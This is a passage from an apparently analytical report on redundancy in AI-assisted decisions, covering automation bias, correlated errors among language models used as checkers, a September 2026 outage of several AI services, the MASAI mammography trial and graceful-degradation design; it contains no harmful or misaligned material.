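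Professionals do this too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below shows the result of applying the correlation formula to the published averages.

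| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.56 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group had a higher correlation than the 0.3 in the example above. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the suggestions' influence on the radiologists probably explains most of the correlation. It may not explain all of it, because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image and nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 without one.

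One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw its advice from the start. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so they also rejected some good advice. They took no longer, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

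Answering first therefore makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It also gives a manager a record of what the person thought before the machine could influence them. A rule could send every case where that first answer differs from the machine's to a third reader, before the person can revise their answer to match. The manager could also use the records to estimate *c*, if somebody later established the right answers for a sample of cases.

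### Leaving it to the other checker

If Sagan is right about shirking, adding another person to watch the machine will lead each person to do less. Experiments in which two people check the same automation mostly support this. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated the flight task with two-person crews. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people who shared the monitoring with a partner checked the automation less than people who worked alone. Pairs did no better than individuals, even when a failure counted as found if either partner noticed it.

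In the formula, shirking raises *p* and *q*, and it can cancel the benefit of a second checker even if *c* is zero. Suppose a lone checker misses 20 per cent of errors. Two such checkers, working independently and as hard as before, would miss 4 per cent. If each relaxes and misses 45 per cent, together they miss about 20 per cent, no better than the lone checker. Keeping the two apart would not help, because each relaxes from knowing that the other exists. A manager would have to give each of them a reason to look properly, perhaps by planting known errors and scoring each person separately.

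Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards and marked what it found. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of them on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on the boards and looked at about as much of them, so those working after the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking at. Checking only that they had opened every picture would not have revealed this.

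### AI models that make the same mistakes

A second AI model that never sees the first one's answer cannot defer to it or leave the work to it. But the two models may not differ enough to fail independently, since developers train most language models on overlapping text and by similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

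Leading models often err on the same questions, which is a problem for anyone who buys the two best models to check each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, close to the 7.4 that the formula gives for an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56. The overlap doesn't seem to arise only because good models fail on the hardest questions, where everyone falls for the same tempting answer. The correlation between leading models on the main test barely changed after allowing for difficulty, as measured by the failures of smaller models.

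The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, with an error rate of about 34 per cent, but the formula suggests that one of them could still be the better second check.

| Second judge beside a leading model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6% |
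| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |

The small model leaves fewer shared errors, but somebody has to settle a disagreement in about a third of cases. If nobody can do that, the second leading model is more practical.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth is

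*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*),

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Had the models been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in 11.

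The same pattern appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This is a reason to prefer a human second opinion to one from another model, if the person gives it without seeing the first model's answer. But these figures don't show how closely a person's errors correlate with a model's, which an organisation would have to measure on its own cases.

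Using a different kind of machine does not guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria, and found that their errors were correlated. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include overly literal reading and a tendency not to award top marks.

Yet some pairs of models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. The scores of eight weaker models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90, but those of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. This runs against the finding that better models are more alike, though 62 tasks is a small sample and the study measured the size of deviations rather than shared wrong answers.

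Buyers may be able to look for pairs of models that are less likely to fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing patterns of 38 models by measuring how much a compression program could shorten their responses when it processed them together, adjusting for how often each character appeared. Across ten separate tests, pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs that differed least. Differences in what the responses meant did not predict shared errors in the same way. The relationship between writing patterns and shared errors is modest, and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a team more accurate.

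### The outages of 3 September 2026

Models also have to be available. A company that depends on one AI service may plan to switch to a competitor's if it fails, but both services can be down at once. On 3 September 2026, three of the biggest services failed within 80 minutes of one another. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

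Anthropic first reported errors in its Claude models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, the model from SpaceXAI, failed at about 6:30 and stayed down for about three and a half hours. At 7:43 a routing error began blocking some OpenAI users from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI applied a fix at 8:17 but later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic's problems ended at 9:16.

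Two of the competitors, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, shared computing capacity. Anthropic had agreed in May to use the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so one fault could plausibly have disabled both Grok and Claude. But SpaceXAI did not say which partners it meant, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue", and it also rents capacity from other companies.

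Some people speculated that OpenAI's outage happened because users locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's trouble began last, which is consistent with that explanation but also with coincidence. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error, and the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had brought ChatGPT down. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no outages in their cloud services that day, which counts against a failure at one of the big cloud providers. A day later, nobody had publicly confirmed a common cause.

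Correlated outages are a risk to customers whatever the cause. Suppose two services are each down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. With a correlation of 0.1, that rises to about nine and a half hours. Shared data centres could cause such a correlation. So could users switching services during an outage, because a service that normally runs near capacity cannot handle a competitor's customers as well. An analyst quoted by ITPro advised companies to use several models, but also to trace the infrastructure behind them and keep procedures that need no AI.

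### Why a dependent check can still be worth having

None of this makes a second check useless. With the software that misses 10 per cent of errors and the official who misses 5 per cent, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | Errors the official stops, out of the 100 in 1,000 that the software misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 88 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 62 |
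| 0.69 | 5.0% | 50 |

The last row is the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, because two checkers cannot both miss more errors than the better one misses alone. Even at that correlation, the official stops half of what the software lets through. At a correlation of 0.3, the official provides nearly four fifths of the benefit of an independent checker, but five times as many errors get through. A manager deciding whether to employ the official can mostly ignore a correlation of that size, but it matters to one who promises the public that only one faulty application in 200 will get through.

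Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, when independence would have predicted less than one. But an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, so comparing the outputs of two programs would still have exposed the great majority of failures.

How an organisation combines the checks matters as much as how dependent they are on one another. Majority voting discards a correct answer if only one check gives it. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, far more than the majority got right. Referring every disagreement to a lawyer would flag nearly all the errors, but it would produce many referrals, and the lawyer would still have to work out which model was right.

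Reducing the correlation can also help more, with less effort, than improving the checker. In the example, halving the official's miss rate to 2.5 per cent while the correlation stays at 0.3 cuts the errors that get through from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. Halving the correlation instead cuts them to 1.5 per cent. Hiding the software's answer until the official has decided might achieve that with almost no extra effort, whereas making the official more accurate would require training or more time for each file.

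The reply assumes that each checker works as well with a partner as alone. The paired-monitoring experiments cast doubt on that, so the formula should use the figures people achieve when they know somebody else is checking.

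## What happens to the reliability of AI-assisted decisions?

The formulas for shared misses count only the errors that a checker catches, but a checker who can overrule a machine may also replace its right answers with wrong ones. Suppose an AI decides yes-or-no applications and gets 90 per cent of them right. An official reviews every decision, corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors and overturns 5 per cent of its right answers. In 10,000 applications, the official corrects 400 errors but introduces 450. The pair is right 89.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. If the AI were right only 80 per cent of the time, the same official would correct 800 errors and introduce 400, and the pair would be right 84 per cent of the time.

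### When a reviewer lowers the score

Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. The accuracy of the pair is

*A*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *A*)*k*.

The reviewer helps only if the errors corrected, (1 − *A*)*k*, outnumber the errors introduced, *Aw*. That means

*A* < *k*/(*k* + *w*).

With *k* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.05, the limit is about 88.9 per cent.

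| Accuracy of the AI | Errors corrected in 10,000 cases | Errors introduced | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,600 | 300 | 73.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 400 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 200 | 475 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 40 | 495 | 94.45% |

The official's skill is the same in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overturn. An organisation that keeps improving its AI will therefore reach a point where removing the official raises measured accuracy and saves a salary.

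Scoring reviewers on accuracy can have a similar effect without anyone losing a job. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, an official who approves everything unread scores 95 per cent, while the conscientious official scores 92.25 per cent. A better remedy is to help reviewers overturn fewer of the AI's right answers. If the conscientious official overturned 2 per cent of them instead of 5, the review would improve accuracy for any AI that is right less than about 95 per cent of the time.

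All these figures depend on the cases used to measure accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 95 per cent of cases like those in its test data but only 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, such as applications under a new law. Removing the official then raises accuracy by 2.75 percentage points on familiar cases and lowers it by 13 on unfamiliar ones. Overall accuracy still improves unless unfamiliar cases make up more than 17.5 per cent of the total. If they make up 2 per cent, keeping the official is justified only if an error on an unfamiliar case does at least about ten times as much harm as an error on a familiar one.

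The official provides two other benefits that a yearly average doesn't show. First, the official reduces errors when unfamiliar cases arrive together, as they often do. In a batch of 10,000 unfamiliar cases, the AI alone would make 4,000 errors, while the official and the AI together would make 2,700. Second, the official's decisions can show a manager that something has changed, even if the manager doesn't know the right answer to any of the cases, because the official overrules the AI on 6.75 per cent of familiar cases and 19 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

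Human reviewers can notice a failing AI only if they stay as alert on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, and people often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Clinicians had not detected the problem in routine use. Keeping people in the process therefore does not ensure that anyone will notice when an AI is failing.

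### People with AI against the better of the two

The invented official performs worse than the AI because of the numbers chosen, but real reviewers often perform worse than AI too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

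Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value means the human-AI combination did worse.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
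| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A vendor could truthfully say that people did much better with AI than without it, as the first row shows. But the second row shows that, on average, an organisation would have done better still by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger. The first row may also overstate the benefit of AI, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers more readily publish studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the second row.

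Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show why the relative ability of people and AI matters. They used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with the same 73 per cent accuracy for different tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

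An AI that is right 73 per cent of the time gives 2.7 right answers for every wrong one. By the reviewer formula, a reviewer must therefore be at least 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. The bird-watchers met this threshold, but the hotel reviewers did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this directly.

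The advantage for creative work rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Writing a document includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are far too few to establish that this works better.

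Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that participants had no chance to learn how to use this information. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the 74 publications included conditions with such feedback.

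Explanations looked much more useful when people also received feedback. With both explanations and feedback, the average *g* against the better of people and AI was +0.30 (95 per cent credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations alone, it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). But no experiment compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the studies may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

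Feedback is also slow or absent in much real work. A radiologist may not learn of a missed tumour for two years, and an official may never learn whether a rejected applicant deserved a grant. Even with good feedback, people learn how reliable the AI has been on past cases, which could mislead them when the cases change.

The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI from 2023 or earlier. As models overtake people at more tasks, more combinations will resemble the last row of the table, unless people also get better at using the advice. Sánchez reports an early sign of this from a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access evidently failed to use most of what the model offered, though one trial with written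 cases cannot show how doctors would do with patients.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person may be worth including to prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI alone is more accurate overall. When the invented official reviews the AI that is 90 per cent accurate, the official corrects 400 errors and introduces 450. Leaving aside its own cost, the review is worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than 12.5 per cent more harmful than the introduced ones. Few organisations could rule that out without recording how much harm each kind of error does.

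### One reader instead of two

Breast screening provides the largest test of trading human redundancy for efficiency. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) because one may see a tumour that the other misses. The Swedish MASAI trial replaced most second readings with an AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

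Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group of about 53,000, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

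*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a 45 per cent reduction, close to the 44 per cent the trial measured. Fewer second readings might have meant more missed tumours, so the researchers set a safety limit. Healthcare in Europe reported that this limit required more than three cancers to be detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a usual rate of five.

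The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some grow quickly between screenings, and others were already visible on the earlier mammogram.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
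| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial: it tested whether screening with AI was worse than double reading by more than an agreed margin, which was 20 per cent for interval cancers. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result was within the margin. But the difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12 per cent as a reduction achieved by the AI, which is more than the trial established. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, the AI group would have about 17 more interval cancers than with double reading.

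The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Some of the extra cancers found might have surfaced at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment.

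*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Despite these doubts, the result counts against the view that removing redundancy must lower routine performance. The programme gave up nearly half of its human readings and found more cancers. Non-randomised results from ordinary screening programmes point the same way. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while the reading workload fell by a third.

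However, the AI in this trial both replaced second readers and helped the remaining ones. The extra tumours found with the help of its marks may have outnumbered those missed without a second reader. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD separated some of these effects. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading but did not reduce the number of readings by radiologists.

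*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same trial, one radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did the AI alone. The AI alone found 2 per cent fewer than the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. A health service that looked only at these figures could argue for removing the last radiologist too. The MASAI researchers do not support that, and their method keeps at least one radiologist on every examination.

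### What the screening trial did not test

MASAI measured how well screening performs while the AI is working. Its reported outcomes don't show what happens during an outage, after a gradual change in the images or patients, or after radiologists have relied on the software for years.

During an outage, a programme that went back to double reading would need about 80 per cent more readings than with AI. A mammogram can wait a few days to be read, so a short outage would cause delay rather than missed tumours. In a long outage, managers would have to let the queue grow or accept a single reader without AI, which the trial did not test. Much would depend on how they had used the time AI saved. Gommers suggests that radiologists could move to other clinical tasks, from which they could presumably return in an emergency. A hospital that had instead employed fewer radiologists would have no spare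 ones to call back.

A gradual decline in the AI's accuracy, often called drift, would be harder to notice. New X-ray machines, a software update or a different mix of patients could cause it. The trial used only one AI system and one type of machine. When the AI misses a tumour, it may give the examination a low score, so that only one person reads it, and leave the image unmarked for that reader. The design therefore allows a small common-cause failure, in which a single error weakens two safeguards. The trial's good results show that this happened too rarely there to outweigh the benefits, but drift could make it more common.

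Such a decline would show up only slowly in interval cancers. At the trial's interval-cancer rate, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year can expect about 78 of them, give or take about 9 by chance. If drift raised the rate by a fifth, there would be about 16 more. That is less than twice the chance variation, so the increase might not stand out in one year's figures, and the last of those cancers would not appear for two years. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that health services need continuous monitoring because the AI's effects might vary over time.

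The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and had presumably developed their skill by reading without AI. Later radiologists may not have that background, and the disputed fall in Polish doctors' unaided detection during colonoscopy is some reason to measure how well they detect cancer without AI. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If they all choose the same product, one faulty update could affect every region at once.

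### Training an AI for its team

If a reviewer and an AI can do worse together than the AI alone, an optimiser might change the AI rather than remove the reviewer. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed training an AI to maximise the combined result of the person and the AI (*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, 2020). In their setting, the AI gives an answer and states its confidence, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the case unaided.

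A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *β*. Solving a case costs the person *λ* in time and effort. If the person is right with probability *h* when working alone, solving is worth (1 + *β*)*h* − *β* − *λ* on average. Accepting an answer that is right with probability *m* is worth (1 + *β*)*m* − *β*. A rational person who trusts the AI's stated confidence therefore accepts when that confidence is at least

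*h* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

In the main experiments, the person is always right (*h* = 1), a mistake deducts one point (*β* = 1) and solving the task deducts half a point (*λ* = 0.5). The person therefore accepts any AI answer with a confidence of 75 per cent or more. Below that, the person ignores the answer and solves the task, so the team earns 0.5 points whatever the AI answered. Training for the team shifts effort from improving the accuracy of these ignored answers, as ordinary training does, to improving answers that people will accept.

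An invented example shows how the less accurate AI can be the better teammate. In 100 cases, one AI is 95 per cent sure of 40 answers and 70 per cent sure of the rest. A second AI is 95 per cent sure of 60 answers and 50 per cent sure of the rest. If their confidence is justified, the first is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 77 per cent. But the person can accept 60 answers from the second AI and only 40 from the first, and has to work out the other cases alone. If an accepted answer earns 0.9 points on average and a case the person works out earns 0.5, the team with the second AI averages 0.74 points a case and the team with the first averages 0.66.

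Bansal and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets on credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, with two types of AI. Their training target, called expected utility, scores each accepted answer by the probability the AI gave to the correct outcome. Expected utility rose in six of the eight comparisons. They also calculated the points the team would earn based on whether its decisions were right or wrong, and these fell in all eight. On the hospital data, the simpler AI's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the points earned fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

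An AI can raise expected utility without changing any decision, by becoming more confident in answers that were already right. The mismatch persisted when the researchers searched simple models exhaustively, so better search alone would not remove it. The experiments support the idea that an AI's accuracy and its usefulness to a team can differ, but this training method did not improve decisions on the real data.

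The experiments simulated a person who always follows the acceptance rule, and no real people took part. The researchers warn that in real settings such a policy "can be dangerous", because an AI that has long been right can fail unexpectedly when conditions change. In the invented example, if unfamiliar cases cut the accuracy of the confident answers from 95 to 60 per cent while the AI stays just as confident, the team that accepts 60 answers falls from 0.74 points to 0.32, and the one that accepts 40 falls from 0.66 to 0.38. The team that did better on routine cases now does worse than the other, and both do worse than the person alone, who scores 0.5.

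### Switching between two models

People do not always follow advice as mechanically as the simulated person did, and may stop listening to an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores the AI when confident and, when unsure, follows it with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which the two agree. If the AI disagrees with the person on 30 per cent of the confident cases, the person therefore follows it on only 70 per cent of the unsure ones.

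To earn people's trust, an AI has to agree with them where they are confident, even if they are wrong, but to be useful it has to be right where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, improving a single model on one of these goals can make it worse on the other. They therefore train two models, an aligned one that imitates people's confident answers and a complementary one that concentrates on cases people find hard. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

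The system was tested on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. The simulated person was right 65.1 per cent of the time.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
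| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the best team result, about four percentage points above the single model trained for the team. But the switching system alone was right 82.6 per cent of the time, so adding the person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. By the standard of the 2024 meta-analysis, it would have been better to leave the person out. Pairing did help with the single model trained for the team, where the person and the model together were nearly six points more accurate than either alone.

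The researchers had also stopped training each model once it reached roughly human accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute, so the comparison provides little evidence about a much stronger AI. As in the earlier work, they simulated the team's decisions using accuracy and confidence data from a pilot study with people.

Amin and colleagues examined one fault in a simulation of college admissions. As they made the system choose the wrong model more often, its advantage shrank steadily instead of collapsing. This is a form of graceful degradation, but the simulation covers only mistakes in choosing between two working models, not what happens when the complementary model itself begins to fail. The photographs used for testing also showed the same ten categories as those used for training.

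The way the system earns trust could make a failure of the complementary model more harmful. Suppose people are right on 50 per cent of the cases they find hard, and the model is right on 80 per cent. People who follow the model 90 per cent of the time would be right on 77 per cent of these cases, and people who follow it 60 per cent of the time would be right on 68 per cent. If the model's accuracy on these cases fell to 40 per cent, the more trusting group would be right on 41 per cent and the less trusting group on 44 per cent. People would have little reason to become suspicious, because the aligned model would still agree with them on easy cases.

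### A minimum standard for failure

Both training methods measure routine performance, the team's average result on cases like those the AI learned from. That average reflects the AI's ordinary mistakes, but not the effects of an outage, a sudden change in the cases or a person having forgotten how to work without the AI.

Trautman (2017), in *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, proposed the standard that a team should never do worse than either member would alone, however unreliable the other becomes. If the AI is faulty, it should not impair the person, and if the system misjudges the person's intentions, the team should do at least as well as the AI would alone. Trautman gives the example of a wheelchair whose user and software share control. If the user steers left around an obstacle and the software steers right, averaging the two safe commands sends the chair into the obstacle.

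The standard is hard to meet in full, because someone or something must recognise which member to follow. People who sometimes rely on an AI will follow some of its wrong answers, and on those cases they will do worse than they would have alone. It is more realistic to apply the standard to a whole period of failure. In the flight simulation, students with an imperfect aid fell far short of the standard, because they missed many events that students without an aid noticed.

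Researchers could check part of this with data from past experiments, if they kept the results for each case. Berger and colleagues want them to publish such data to study how people learn to use AI. The same data would show how a team performed on only the cases its AI got wrong, compared with people who had no AI.

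## Designs that try to keep both

A minimum standard for how well a system works when part of it fails is easier to accept if it costs little in normal operation. Some designs save money by using a safeguard selectively. For example, a hospital may call in extra staff only on crowded days, or a screening programme may have a second radiologist read only the riskiest mammograms. Other designs specify in advance which functions a damaged system should drop, or keep people in practice while the machine does most of the work.

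### Ranking functions before anything fails

A planned degraded mode is a reduced set of functions that the designer chooses in advance for a damaged system. The system drops the least important functions first.

Glaß, Lukasiewycz and colleagues (2009), in *Incorporating Graceful Degradation into Embedded System Design*, build this ranking into the optimisation. Their simplest example has two processors and two functions of two tasks each. Suppose the functions are a car's brake control and its radio, and each processor has a 0.9 probability of still working after some years. If each function has one task on each processor, the brakes need both processors and work with probability 0.81. If brake control has one processor to itself and the radio has the other, the brakes work with probability 0.9. The probability that everything works is 0.81 in both layouts, so a designer who compares only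 whole-system reliability has no reason to prefer the second.

Their method therefore scores a design by

*w*₁*T*₁ + *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃,

where each *T* is the average time before the system can no longer run one of its modes, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The search looks for designs that combine a high score with small size and low power consumption.

The test case resembled a car's electronics, with 11 control units on one shared data line. It had one safety-critical function, two standard ones and three for comfort. The table shows four of the designs the searches produced, with size and power in the study's own units. Only the search that took degradation into account found designs B and C.

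| Design | Size | Power | Years until it loses full function | Years until it loses standard functions | Years until it loses the safety-critical function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 197 | 805 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 20.59 |
| B | 319 | 869 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 82.92 |
| C | 318 | 938 | 4.28 | 5.37 | 245.27 |
| D | 396 | 990 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 266.81 |

Design C is a fifth smaller than D and uses 5 per cent less power, yet it keeps full function almost as long as D and the safety-critical function 92 per cent as long. It is the only one of the four designs in which dropping the comfort functions keeps the standard ones running longer, by about a year on average. Its protection still makes it 61 per cent larger than A. Design B is also larger than A and loses full function sooner, but its safety-critical function lasts four times as long.

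With equal weights, an extra year of full function adds as much to the score as an extra year of the safety-critical function, although the first would be a 23 per cent improvement on design C and the second only 0.4 per cent. A designer who cares about both has to choose weights that allow for this difference in scale.

While the car is running, a monitoring unit called the observer tracks which parts work. If the current mode becomes impossible, the observer selects the most important mode that the surviving parts can support, then rearranges the tasks with as few changes as possible. In 10,000 simulated sequences of failures, choosing a response took between 9 and 21 microseconds on average. The whole scheme depends on the observer, which Glaß and colleagues assume is highly reliable and can detect a defect in any part. If a part gives wrong outputs and the observer fails to detect the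 fault, no degradation plan will start.

The case study also had no driver. In a joint system, some of the work the machine drops falls on a person, so the ranking has to account for that person's workload. Suppose a controller has 30 per cent of their capacity to spare. If losing the route planner would take up 20 per cent of their capacity and losing the conflict warnings would take up 40, the controller can absorb the first loss but not the second. If functions are ranked only by how much computing they need, the system could easily drop the warnings first.

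### Shifting tasks as the load changes

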